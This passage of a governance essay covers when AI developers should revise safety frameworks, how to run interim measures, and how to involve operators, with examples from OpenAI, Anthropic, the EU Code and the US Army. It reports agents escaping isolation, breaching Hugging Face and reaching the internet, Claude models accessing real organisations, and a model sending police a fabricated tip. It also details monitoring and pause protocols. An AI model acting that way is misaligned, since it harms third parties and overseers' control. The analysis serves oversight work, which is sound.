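Signatories of the EU Code can't always wait for the annual date. They must assess their framework sooner if they have "reasonable grounds to believe" that something has materially undermined it, or will do so. Samwald and colleagues give three examples:

- The company will develop models in a materially different way, which could make their risks unacceptable.
- A serious incident or near miss suggests that the risks are already unacceptable.
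- The risks have changed or probably will, for instance because safeguards have become less effective or a model has gained new abilities.

None of the examples involves new tools or new uses, which matter most for agents. The Code covers these in its separate rules for Model Reports, in which a company explains to the AI Office why it considers a model's risks acceptable. The company must update the report if something materially undermines that explanation, such as access to additional tools or integration into other software. Giving an agent the password to a company's servers could therefore require an update to the report on that model. The company would need to reassess its framework only if it had grounds to think the framework was no longer adequate.

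The Code's best idea about triggers is also in its rules for Model Reports, which require the company to state the foreseeable conditions under which its case for the model would no longer hold. If one of them occurs, the company has grounds for an update, and it will find it hard to claim that the event was unimportant because it named the condition in advance. When the company's own change to a model makes an update necessary, it must finish the update before putting the changed model on the market, so the report does not lag behind those changes. The Code has no matching requirement for frameworks, though it could easily include one.

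METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template based on the European and Californian rules. It repeats the Code's three examples almost word for word and adds California's 30 days for publication. METR cautions that the template does not represent what it would recommend if regulation did not require it. The template is more concrete about when to retest a model, and the occasions include:

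- each doubling of effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with more efficient training methods
- the end of each round of further training
- before new teams get access to the model
- before the model gets new tools
- before the model runs significant internal operations.

An engineer can tell whether one of these events has happened without deciding whether it is "material". The same events would work just as well as triggers for reviewing a rule.

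Anthropic's trigger for internal models relies much more on judgement, because the 30 days it has to publish an analysis begin only when it determines that a model could pose significantly greater risks. It compares each model with those it has already analysed publicly, so a series of small increases in risk should eventually count as significant. In its next Risk Report, Anthropic must also consider whether its decisions about internal deployments since the last report still seem reasonable. The EU Code is stricter, because the duty begins when a company has reasonable grounds. A regulator who later read the logs could argue that the company had those grounds in March, even if nobody there acknowledged it until June.

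It helps if someone outside management can also call for a review. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses some of the company's directors, has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report.

### Dates and triggers compared

A fixed review date applies even when everyone is busy or would rather not do the review, and outsiders can often check whether a company met it. But the date doesn't depend on events, so under an annual schedule it still takes six months on average before anyone starts reviewing a change in how AI is deployed.

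A trigger can start a review within days, but only if someone declares that the trigger has been met. The people who know most about a change may also be the ones whose project would stop if the review went badly. In Operation Provide Comfort, helicopter pilots complained about radar locks that would meet any sensible definition of a near miss, but commanders changed the rules only after the shootdown.

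Suppose a company reviews a rule every year, and its triggers for early review pick up half of all changes, each after one month. The average wait between a change and a review falls from six months to about three and a half, roughly what a review every seven months would achieve without triggers. The longest wait is still 12 months, because the other half of changes wait for the annual review. If nobody declares a trigger, the annual review still holds the average wait to six months, which is a good reason to keep it.

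Nobody can argue that a date has not arrived. A company that sets its own date can, however, move it.

### Anthropic's move from three months to six

In October 2024, Anthropic doubled the interval between comprehensive assessments of its models after completing a round three days late. It said the delay had given its teams time to improve elicitation (getting a model to show its full abilities), which had produced better tests. Under the new rule, an assessment was due after six months of accumulated improvements to a trained model, or sooner if effective compute had grown fourfold.

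Anthropic also admitted that day that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. This supports its concern about quality, because tests without these techniques can underestimate what a model can do, and a serious underestimate would do more harm than a three-day delay.

The remedy was nevertheless out of proportion to the problem, because Anthropic had overrun by three days and gave itself about ninety more. It could have allowed two weeks' grace, or kept a quick test every quarter and run the full assessment twice a year. The EU Code now similarly distinguishes "lighter-touch" evaluations during a model's life from full assessments. If the length of task that the best models can complete doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 1.7 in three months and 2.8 in six. The compute trigger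 should catch the part of that growth that comes from larger models, but the rest would go twice as long without a full assessment.

The company's other remedies followed a similar pattern. It reported four shortfalls:

| Shortfall | Response |
|---|---|
| The latest round finished three days late | Clarified and lengthened the interval |
| Staff had replaced a specified set of test tasks without updating the policy | Removed the ambiguity about whether this was allowed |
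| Tests in one area were not designed to show a required sixfold safety margin | Changed the policy to reflect that its methods could not measure the margin |
| Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques | Began tracking the gaps systematically |

Anthropic changed the text in three of the four cases and relied on changing its practice only in the last. Each edit is defensible, since a company can't meet a safety margin that nobody knows how to measure. Anthropic also disclosed all of this voluntarily and judged that the shortfalls had posed minimal risk. But when a company rewrites most of the requirements it missed, readers can't easily tell whether it has learned something or just made its requirements easier to meet.

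Anthropic has since adopted a sensible principle for its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals for improving its safeguards. It promises to try not to make a goal less ambitious simply because it can't achieve it. Under that principle, Anthropic would have needed a reason beyond the missed deadline to lengthen the evaluation interval. It did give one, and the reason is plausible, but it doesn't justify doubling the interval without evidence that longer intervals produce better tests. Anthropic offered no such evidence, though it had begun tracking gaps in elicitation and could have published how many it found before and after the change.

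In July 2026, Anthropic introduced the 30-day delay in its Risk Reports partly for the same reason, so that staff could be thorough without having to add recent changes at short notice.

### Writing a rule that combines both

The invented company could attach the following review clause to its approval rule:

1. The head of security reviews this rule every 1 March and 1 September, whether or not anything has changed.
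2. A review also starts within five working days if:
   - the agent gains a tool or access to another system
   - the agent runs more than twice as many commands a day as at the last review
   - staff typically approve a command in under three seconds
   - managers grant a third exception for the same reason
   - this company or another has an incident or near miss with a similar agent.
3. Anyone who operates, tests or monitors the agent can declare that one of these events has happened. The head of security can refuse a review only in writing, with a copy to the board.
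4. Each review ends within 30 days with a written decision to keep the rule or change it, and the reasons.
5. A review under clause 2 does not postpone the next date in clause 1.
6. Only the board can change these dates and events, and no change applies to a review that is already due.

Software can check most of the events in clause 2 without anyone deciding whether they are material. The jump from twenty commands a day to four thousand would have met the second condition on the first morning, but the company took six weeks to notice the problem. The exact numbers are guesses, which the company should correct as it learns. It will also fail to anticipate some events, so it still needs the dates in clause 1.

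Clause 3 addresses the weakness in Anthropic's 30-day rule by letting people other than management start the process and by creating a record when management refuses. Clause 6 comes from the 2024 case. Under it, the company may still decide that its reviews are too frequent, but it has to complete the overdue one first.

Too many triggers would recreate the problem Anthropic described, with staff rushing through reviews to meet the next deadline. If the agent's workload doubled every month, clause 2 would trigger a new review every month. The company can limit the burden by reviewing only the affected rule when a trigger is met and leaving the rest of the document until the scheduled date. If the same event keeps triggering reviews that change nothing, the board should raise the threshold for that event and record why.

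## Running systems while the written rules are out of date

When the engineer at the invented company finds staff approving commands in under a second, the new rule is still 15 weeks away, so the company has to decide what its agent may do until then. It can stop the agent's night work, restrict the agent more tightly than the old rule does, grant a written exception to the old rule, or carry on as before.

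### What each choice costs

Stopping the agent is the safest choice and the easiest to check, but the company loses the agent's work while its competitors' agents keep running. It may also lose the tests that would show whether a safer arrangement is good enough. OpenAI had this problem in August 2026. It had paused many workloads involving Astra, the model it later rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, until it could move them to more secure systems. It chose to move safety research first.

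An interim measure is a rule or restriction that applies until the main document is revised, so that some of the work can continue. The company could let the agent run overnight but block it from deleting data or contacting outside networks. An engineer could set that up in an afternoon, but nobody would have tested it, so it might block harmless work or miss something dangerous.

An exception temporarily loosens the old rule. The rule requires a person to approve every command, but reviewing 4,000 commands a night would take 33 hours at 30 seconds each. The company could record an exception that lets the agent read files without approval for two months. Reading is the least dangerous thing the agent does, but the exception still removes a protection, so the company should add another, such as a daily check of which files the agent opened.

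Carrying on under outdated rules takes no immediate effort, so it usually happens by default. It is also the worst choice here, because the log records thousands of approvals a night, and a manager who looks only at the totals will think somebody is checking the agent's work.

| Choice | Main cost | Who should be able to order it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Lost work and delayed tests | Anyone who operates or monitors the system |
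| Add a stricter interim measure | Some lost work, and mistakes made in haste | The head of security, on the same day |
| Grant a recorded exception | Weaker protection | Whoever approves the main document, and never the team that asked |
| Continue under the old text | A risk that nobody has assessed | The same approver, in writing and with reasons |

The authority to stop an agent should be broad because a mistaken stop usually costs little. If a pause costs C and would prevent an incident costing H, it is worth ordering whenever the chance of the incident exceeds C/H. Suppose a lost night costs the company $20,000 and a breach would cost $10 million. Pausing is then worthwhile if the chance of a breach is above 0.2%. An operator reading a log at night can't tell a 0.2% chance from zero, so an operator who is unsure should stop the agent.

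Fewer people should be able to restart the agent than to stop it. Someone senior outside the project should decide when to restart. The project's manager will tend to restart too early, because the manager is held responsible for the lost nights while much of the damage from a breach falls on other people. The calculation assumes that alarms are fairly rare. If false alarms stop the agent every night, C adds up and staff start to ignore the alarm.

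### What OpenAI's safeguards had covered

OpenAI used all of these options in 2026. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had got around the controls meant to isolate them, and they also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model similar in scale to the already released GPT-5.6 Sol.

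The written thresholds offered little protection here. OpenAI had rated Sol "High" for cybersecurity, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The 2025 Preparedness Framework requires safeguards for a model at that level to be in place only by the time it is deployed, so the framework's main requirement did not apply to these internal tests.

OpenAI already monitored many large training runs and most internal use of its coding agents, more than its thresholds required, but it did not monitor these tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

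The company had also switched off the safeguards that protect its public products. In its first disclosure, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) explained that it did this intentionally to measure the most the models could do. That is a good reason to remove a filter that blocks attacks, since the filter would hide the ability being tested, but it is not a good reason to leave out monitoring, which can be done without changing the result. In effect, the tests ran under an exception that left isolation as the main protection. Anyone requesting that exception in writing would have had to name what replaced the missing safeguards.

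OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in these tests can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the public product's instructions and software. It also estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI had used what it learned from its investigation to improve the monitors, specifically to catch the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident.

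Continuing the tests was also a choice, though the people who made it lacked important information. In late May, an internal team noticed agents communicating without permission and reaching the internet. In early July, the security team dealt with an outage that agents had caused, fixed the faults it knew about and let the cyber tests resume. The leaders of that response did not know how significant the other team's observations were. A security alert on 19 July, about seven weeks after the first observation, finally led OpenAI to stop the tests.

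### The pauses and the monitoring rule

After the incident, OpenAI stopped work before writing rules. It deactivated and encrypted the research model. The 21 July disclosure announced strict controls on infrastructure "at the cost of research velocity" and regular briefings for the Safety and Security Committee, a board committee that oversees the company's safety decisions.

On 6 August OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber ability in Astra, which had played no part in the incident. The next day it announced new restrictions. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. OpenAI did not formally judge that Astra had reached the threshold until 1 September, 25 days after it announced the restrictions.

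| Start or announcement | What OpenAI stopped | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| After the July incident | Use of its strongest models in research clusters, where a run could execute code or reach the internet through tools | Workload by workload, under new controls |
| 7 August | Astra work that did not meet the new controls | As each workload met them, with many still waiting on 18 August |
| 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | After two weeks |
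| 18 August | The largest planned reinforcement-learning run | 28 August |
| After 20 September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | After 11 days |

Tying the restart to security controls, as OpenAI did on 7 August, is better than setting a length of time. Staff then know what they have to do to restart their work, and the pause can't end before they have done it. OpenAI did not say in its August posts whether it had set the length of the two-week pause in advance or resumed when it was satisfied with the repairs.

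On 18 August OpenAI announced that it would extend the Preparedness Framework to bring the new safeguards together across training and deployment. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, the company presented the changes as part of a broader tightening, not just a response to the breach. The existing text gave much less guidance on containing a model like Astra during training than on classifying it, and the August measures dealt mostly with containment.

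The wider monitoring requirement was the most detailed of these measures, and for Astra it covered all use with tools. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity each time it produces a token, a short piece of text. When they flag something, more powerful AI systems check the model's reasoning and actions for unauthorised access, data theft, destruction or attempts to defeat safeguards.

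OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system flags concerning activity. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, which is a good default when they are still unsure. But even if both targets are met, a dangerous run could continue for about an hour after the system first flags it, which is a long time for software that acts in seconds.

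OpenAI estimated that monitoring at this level uses compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored (the computing power used to run the models), though the figure varies a lot between workloads. The Next Web called this a fifth of the machine, which overstates it because the 20% applies only to the monitored work. If that work used a quarter of a company's inference compute, monitoring would add 5% to the total.

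A week later OpenAI added rules on who must respond to a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. These rules address the early July failure more directly than any detector would, because a team had already seen the problem but the information did not reach the people deciding whether to continue.

### September to November

OpenAI had not updated its framework when it restarted its largest training run on 28 August. On 1 September it concluded, under the 2025 text, that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. For a time, the company used the old framework to govern model releases and a series of posts to govern training.

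On 20 September, isolation failed again despite having been strengthened, and a model in training got limited access to the live internet. This time the monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This is better evidence of how well the monitoring works than the replay of the July incident, because OpenAI could not have tuned its monitors to this event in advance. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports.

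On 28 September OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before any company continues a frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, though OpenAI described that standard as an "aspirational north star" and doubted that AI developers could yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. Under this wording, a company could continue a run with documentation that falls short of a safety case. OpenAI proposed this as a requirement for companies but did not set a date from which it will itself stop any run that lacks the documents.

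OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, is the fullest account of the practices the company had developed. A model goes through research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move. It has no live internet access during training. OpenAI relies more on isolation and monitoring at that stage because it knows less about how the model behaves, and relies more on the model's own training once staff and customers give it wider access. Monitoring now covers most settings and every internal deployment with tools.

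IT之家 reports that a new "Control Room" can halt a research workload's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The length of a future incident will therefore depend mostly on how long people take to notice it and give the order.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a new framework by 1 December 2026, 105 days after announcing the rewrite. In mid-November, *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (Kumari) still described the company as testing models under the Preparedness Framework. It is also unclear who is doing the rewriting. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team in July, which the company disputes (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

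### Anthropic's early reports and its own incidents

Anthropic took a less demanding interim measure with its early sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. Once a model could automate enough AI research, its policy at the time required an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks from a model pursuing its own aims and explaining how the company had reduced them. Anthropic judged, with some doubt, that Opus 4.6 had not reached that point, but did similar work anyway.

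This made the uncertain judgement matter less. If Anthropic was wrong about Opus 4.6, it already had much of the analysis that the policy called for, and if it was right, it had spent some staff time on a report it didn't strictly need. Two weeks after the Opus 4.6 report, version 3.0 of the policy made regular Risk Reports a requirement. But a report doesn't restrain a model, and a company that discovers a serious risk while writing one still has to decide whether to stop.

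OpenAI applied the same reasoning when it restricted Astra in August, though it gave up much more by doing so. Each company had a model near a threshold, could not tell from its tests whether the model had crossed it, and acted as though it might have.

In a different sort of problem, Anthropic disclosed in July that three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations during its own misconfigured evaluations. The company mainly blamed its test software and operations, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by a security company executive. Because of a misunderstanding with an outside evaluation partner, the test machines were connected to the live internet, although the models had been told they were in an offline simulation.

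If that account is right, whether anyone had checked the machines mattered more than the written rule. The most useful immediate measure would be to stop such tests until someone outside the team running them has confirmed that each machine is offline. A company can order that in a day and keep the check permanently without rewriting its safety framework.

Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for new advanced models by six weeks. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the company told reporters that it had made this decision independently of any safety incident. The delay is therefore weak evidence of how Anthropic handles a rule that has just failed.

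An interim measure also cannot deal with an incident that nobody has found. TechRadar reports that one of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and that the incident went undetected for 72 days. A pause ordered after the July disclosure could have prevented similar events, but the police would still have had the tip on file with no warning that it was false.

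### Speed against scattered rules

The best argument for interim measures is that they can be put in place quickly. OpenAI restricted work on Astra within a day of concluding that the model might be dangerous, but the revised framework had still not appeared almost four months later. If the company had waited for the new text, it might not have been monitoring the training run that reached the internet in September.

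Interim measures also let a company try a rule before committing to it. Anthropic learned how to write sabotage reports before its policy required Risk Reports. OpenAI expects its guidelines for safety cases to change as it learns more, and a framework written in August would have missed whatever the company learned from the September incident. Some delay in the final text can therefore be useful, provided the temporary rules are clear and somebody is working on the permanent ones.

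OpenAI's were hard to follow from outside. Its monitoring rule changed several times, in separate posts:

- On 7 August it covered all use of Astra as an agent.
- On 18 August it covered reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models of Sol's capability or higher, and all use of Astra with tools.
- In October, Business Today described it as covering all frontier reinforcement-learning runs and evaluations, and internal use of the coding agent Codex.
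- On 18 November it covered most deployment settings and all internal deployments with tools.

Coverage seems to have widened each time, but the posts can still leave it unclear whether a test needs monitoring. Suppose an engineer in December wants to run a tool-using test on a model slightly weaker than Sol. Under the August rule, the test needs no monitoring. Under the October description, it does if the model counts as "frontier", and people may disagree about whether it does. OpenAI's staff may have a single internal list that settles this, but the public can see only the posts.

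It is also unclear which document takes precedence. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* overlaps with the Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI acknowledges that the two may define catastrophic risk differently. OpenAI added requirements in the August and September posts without saying which clause of either document they changed. California requires OpenAI to follow its published framework and justify changes to it, but these duties may not cover a rule that exists only in a blog post. OpenAI could then drop the rule without justifying the change.

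The Next Web argued that until the rewrite is finished, the 20% overhead is the only number anyone can hold OpenAI to. OpenAI also published the scope of the monitoring and its 30-minute targets, but the criticism is mostly right because outsiders can't check whether the company meets any of these figures.

Anthropic had already dealt with part of the precedence problem. Version 3.1 of its policy, from April 2026, makes explicit that the company may pause development whenever it considers this appropriate, even if the policy does not require it. An emergency pause therefore would not conflict with the written rules. However, the clause does not oblige anyone to pause, so it only helps managers who already want to.

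An open-ended interim measure can also make the revision seem less urgent. Once the monitors are running, the old text causes less daily trouble, and busy people have less reason to finish the new one. If the measure is burdensome, people push to end it instead. According to InfoCom, OpenAI says that its September pause hurt it competitively and that it could not know whether other developers applied comparable standards. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, proposed shared safety standards. These would reduce the competitive disadvantage of caution, but a company that has to wait for its competitors before pausing will often pause too late.

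Governments were not well placed to make the decision instead. California officials said that the Hugging Face incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation. On 12 October 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute acknowledged in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* that progress had outpaced several practices for managing risk, especially now that risks arise during development. It offered to help developers establish best practice but did not seek to impose requirements.

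In the same month, US agencies issued practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation. A TechRadar article objects that these practices are written mainly for the organisations running the models and neglect the outside companies that the models may break into. Its author sells security services to such companies, but the objection is fair, because a developer that restricts its own agents has not yet helped anyone whose systems those agents have already entered.

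### What an interim measure should record

Most of these problems come from missing information about what the measure covers, who is responsible for it, when it ends, or which clause it replaces. Neither company's announcement included all four details.

| Entry | OpenAI's monitoring rule of 18 August | Anthropic's sabotage reports |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models of Sol's capability or higher, and all use of Astra with tools | All future frontier models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5 |
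| Owner | Three teams respond to alerts, but no named person owns the rule | No named person |
| End date | None | None, though Risk Reports soon followed in version 3.0 |
| Clause affected | None named | The requirement for an affirmative case |

Anthropic's reports added to a clause instead of replacing it, and a record should show which of the two a measure does. Each measure also needs an owner to answer questions about borderline cases and notice if it stops working. The owner should be able to tighten the measure immediately but need approval to loosen it.

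A temporary restriction should stay in force past its end date until the approver renews or replaces it, and the board should be told that the deadline has passed. If the restriction expired automatically, the company would return to an old rule it already knows is inadequate. An exception should lapse automatically on its end date, so that anyone who wants to keep it has to ask again.

At the invented company, the head of security could issue this notice on the day the engineer reports the problem:

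1. Scope: between 8 p.m. and 8 a.m., the agent may read files on the company's servers without approval. It may not delete data or contact an outside network, even with approval.
2. Owner: the head of security, who checks a sample of the night's activity every morning.
3. End date: 60 days from today. The permission to read files then lapses unless the responsible executive renews it. The ban on deletion and outside contact continues until a new rule is in force.
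4. Clause replaced: the requirement that a person approve every command, during these hours only. All other rules still apply.

The responsible executive has to sign the notice too, because the first sentence of its scope is an exception. The company expects the permanent rule to take 15 weeks, so the permission will run out before the rule is ready. The executive will then have to look at the morning checks, decide whether to renew the permission, and ask the two engineers why the new rule isn't finished.

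## Bringing people with field experience into the writing

At the invented company, two engineers draft the permanent rule in three weeks. They let the agent read files freely but require a person to approve every deletion. Anyone who works the night shift could tell them that the agent creates and deletes about 600 temporary files a night. Checking each deletion for 30 seconds would take five hours, so staff would soon go back to clicking "approve" without reading.

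Field-experienced staff are people who have operated, tested, monitored or defended the systems that a document governs. One of them could catch this mistake quickly, but only if they see the draft.

### What operators know

Operators know which workarounds people use, which steps nobody follows, and which failures somebody fixed before they became incidents. Managers hear little of this, because the form looks the same whether someone did a check carefully or skipped it and ticked the box anyway.

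Safe Work Australia, the country's workplace-safety agency, asked workers, employers, and health and safety representatives about shortcuts. Just over a quarter of workers agreed that they take shortcuts involving little or no risk, compared with 11% of the representatives and 8% of employers. A tenth of workers agreed that they ignore safety rules to get the job done, and 15% agreed that conditions at work stop them from working safely. Workers probably have more chances to cut corners than their employers, so the difference doesn't measure how much employers fail to notice. But an employer who judged the workforce by their own habits would badly underestimate how many workers take shortcuts.

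A drafter can learn about a common workaround without interviewing everyone. If a fraction p of staff use it and the drafter asks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one user is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 26%, asking five people finds a user 78% of the time, and asking ten finds one 95% of the time. If only half of the users will admit it, asking ten people finds one who does 75% of the time. The formula holds only if people pick up habits independently. Ten engineers on one shift probably share their habits, so the drafter should ask people on different teams.

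Operators can also be wrong about danger. In *Catching them at it*, a study of road-maintenance crews, Iszatt-White (2007) distinguished major risks that remain even when crews follow best practice from risks whose known outcomes people underestimate. Crews are excellent sources on the risks that remain, but a drafter should check what they say about the underestimated ones against injury records.

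### Hale and Borys on who should make the rules

In *Working to rule or working safely?*, a two-part study of workplace safety rules, Hale and Borys (2013) make the fullest argument for involving operators. They reviewed research since 1986 from psychology, sociology, ethnography, organisational studies and behavioural economics, and found two opposed views of what a rule is.

Hale and Borys draw on two views of safety rules. In the top-down view, experts work out the safe way to do a job, managers impose it, and any violation is bad behaviour to suppress. In the bottom-up view, operators are the experts, rules grow out of local practice, and much of an operator's skill lies in adapting them to situations the rule-writers did not foresee. Hale and Borys keep formal rules but want the people who follow them to help write them and, more importantly, to help keep them up to date through regular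 discussion with supervisors. The supervisors then take what they learn to the technical, safety and legal experts.

Hale, Borys and Adams, in *Safety regulation*, set out the resulting process in nine steps:

1. Monitor how people use the rule.
2. Evaluate whether it works, including errors, violations and exceptions.
3. Enforce it if it is a good rule.
4. Carry it out and deal with exceptions.
5. Redesign or scrap it if it is bad or superfluous.
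6. Study actual practice to identify the risks and controls, and decide which controls need rules.
7. Write the rule.
8. Test, approve and store it.
9. Tell people about it and train them.

They consider users' involvement particularly important in steps 2 and 5 to 8. A company that only asks operators to comment on a finished draft leaves them out of most of the steps where they could help. By then, others have already decided what went wrong and whether a rule is the right answer.

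Hale and colleagues think involvement in writing the rules matters most for professionals such as pilots and doctors, who are used to devising their own routines and resist rules from people with only superficial knowledge of the work. Engineers who run AI agents fit this description well. People tend to follow the letter of an imposed rule but not its spirit, and if the rule seems unworkable, operators and their supervisors collude in bending it.

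A rule can set a goal, a process for reaching a decision, or an exact action. Rules that specify exact actions are easy to check, but they need more exceptions and more frequent revision. One solution is to set the goal centrally and let people closer to the work write the details. For workplace safety in the Netherlands, employers' federations, unions and professional bodies write catalogues of good practice, which the inspectorate approves and enforces. The catalogues do not reduce the number of detailed rules, but they should make companies feel more responsible for them.

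There is little evidence that any of this makes work safer. Hale, Heijer and Koornneef (2003) were surprised by how little anyone had written about managing safety rules. Ten years later, Hale and Borys offered their framework "for testing in the field". In 2025, *Guided by principles or rules*, by Pilbeam, Denyer and Sutliff, still described the earlier literature as largely conceptual and often without direct empirical evidence.

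Pilbeam and colleagues asked 29 safety professionals to compare rules with broader principles over three workshops and three rounds of surveys. The participants considered both essential, and thought principles were harder to implement but ultimately more effective, especially in complex situations. The study recorded their opinions and did not count accidents. Hale and colleagues cite one of the few studies with a measured outcome, which found that flexible environmental rules raised productivity at electrical utilities and rigid ones lowered it. However, that outcome was productivity rather than safety, and the study compared types of rule, not who had written them.

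Researchers have better evidence that operators know things rule writers miss. One study that Pilbeam and colleagues cite found that coke-factory workers faced conflicting safety rules and had to choose which to break. Whoever wrote each rule could easily have missed the conflict that the workers ran into on the job.

An AI developer could easily run the missing experiment on whether involving operators improves the rules. It could randomly choose half of the rules due for revision, have operators help draft those, and after three months count the workarounds and exception requests for each half. It should also have testers attack the systems under both sets of rules, since there might be fewer workarounds and requests only because operators wrote themselves easier rules.

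### How the US Army writes a manual

Armed forces have been using field experience to write guidance for longer than AI developers have, and they do it more systematically. The US Army's Combined Arms Doctrine Directorate writes the broad manuals, while specialist schools called Centers of Excellence write the detailed ones. New material in a detailed manual can prompt the directorate to re-examine a broad one.

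The people who draft Army field manuals are mostly writers, not specialists in each subject. According to Task & Purpose's *Your next Army Field Manual might be written with AI*, they gather reports and data, write the text, and have experts check it. They use data from exercises in which soldiers test new equipment, and weekly updates from specialists following the war in Ukraine.

Other staff collect the experience. The U.S. Army founded the Center for Army Lessons Learned in 1985 to gather observations from units in training and on operations, and the center circulates findings in handbooks without waiting for a manual to change. In *Combined Arms Doctrine Directorate*, the Army directorate of that name lists using the latest lessons learned among its duties. The U.S. Air Force's *From the Field to the Page* describes a newcomer bringing a notebook to a drafting meeting with the line "When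 comms died, the timeline didn't." The scene looks dramatised, but the note is a good model because it records what broke and what the plan had failed to allow for. A summary written months later would probably leave those details out.

Field Manual 3-0, the Army's main manual on operations, shows how long the whole process takes. Stenson (2021), in *Retired GOs help shape tomorrow's Army doctrine*, describes the plan for one edition:

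| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Previous edition | 2017 |
| Six retired generals review the draft | 17–21 May 2021 |
| First round of comments from across the Army | From July 2021, over several months |
| Second round of comments | Early 2022 |
| Planned publication | 14 June 2022 |

The Army published the manual in October 2022, about 16 months after the generals' review and nearly four months late. Work on the text had begun before the review, so the full revision took more than 16 months.

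The generals spent a week looking for flaws in the logic, organisation and content, an exercise the Army calls a "murder board". One of them, the career logistics officer Claude Christianson, wanted to make the manual more readable because he had found doctrine hard to understand in depth when he tried to apply it. The generals had decades of experience, but as retired officers they were less likely to know how the newest equipment was changing the work. The two rounds of comments gave serving soldiers a chance to add that knowledge.

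Those rounds are slow partly because many people have a say. The U.S. Army's publishing regulation, *AR 25–30* (2021), lets senior headquarters officials formally agree or disagree with a draft that gives them responsibilities. Their agreement also makes them more likely to carry out those responsibilities.

### Drones and AI since 2022

In 2021 the directorate's head, Richard Creed, said a manual like 3-0 usually lasts five to eight years, and he expected the next revision around 2028. The Army updated 3-0 in March 2025, after less than two and a half years. According to the U.S. Army's *Army adapts doctrine force-wide, integrating drone lessons to achieve ‘drone dominance'* (2026), the Army drew on the war in Ukraine for the update and told commanders to protect their forces against constant observation and to make first contact with sensors or unmanned systems where possible.

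The detailed drone manuals took longer. In March 2026, four years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Army was still finalising its manual on the tactical use of small drones and revising the one on defending against them. Creed said most of the past year's effort had gone into supplying drones and learning to use them, and that "we can better determine what the doctrine should say" as forces gain expertise. That is reasonable, since nobody can write down experience that soldiers don't yet have, but soldiers need some guidance while they gain it. The Army's account of its faster process gives no figures for how much time it saves.

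The Joint Chiefs of Staff set clearer targets for doctrine that all the services share. Their *Joint Doctrine Development and Revision Process* (2025) introduced a 300-day process for full revisions and a 100-day process for smaller changes. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every four months, that length would grow by a factor of about 5.5 in 300 days and 1.8 in 100. A 300-day revision is therefore much too slow for a rule about a particular AI system, though it may suit general principles.

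When a gap can't wait, the services can write a joint doctrine note, a short-term text that describes emerging practice but has no authority. They can also update existing publications with chapters on likely future challenges. Both let authors record early experience without presenting it as settled.

Operators can contribute to the joint process if their organisations involve them. The Joint Staff chooses a lead agent, such as one of the services or a regional command, to write the text, based on its expertise and available resources. Technical reviewers can help. The services, the commands, the Joint Staff and the National Guard Bureau vote on disputes, while combat support agencies normally can't. Since November 2025, organisations have not had to send a colonel or civilian equivalent to working groups. That could bring in lower-ranking people with recent experience, or leave meetings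 without anyone able to commit their organisation.

Army writers have started to use AI. Stenson (2026), in *Army doctrine writers embrace AI to speed knowledge to the force*, reports that one tool searches hundreds of texts for historical examples, a task that could take a new author days. The gains so far are small. When one author asked for help with an idea, the tool produced three paragraphs and he kept one sentence. Another tool based a test question on an outdated manual, and the user caught the mistake only because they were an expert on the topic. AI can speed up drafting, but an organisation that used it to replace experts would lose the people who notice such errors.

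The US directive on autonomy in weapons has changed much more slowly. The Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 on 21 November 2012, made small amendments in May 2017, and reissued it on 25 January 2023. A revision was due by then anyway under the department's policy on the age of directives. The 2023 text kept the central requirement that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also reflected the department's newer principles on AI ethics and set up a working group to advise on reviews of proposed weapons.

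Pentagon officials write directives, which are binding policy, in broader terms than a manual on drone tactics. A directive's requirement for appropriate judgement can last ten years because it leaves so much open. People who have tried supervising fifty drones at once should define what appropriate judgement means in that situation, and their answer belongs in a manual, which the Army can revise faster than the directive.

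### Who has this experience at an AI developer

AI developers employ people whose work resembles that of the Army's observers and units, though they are spread across several teams:

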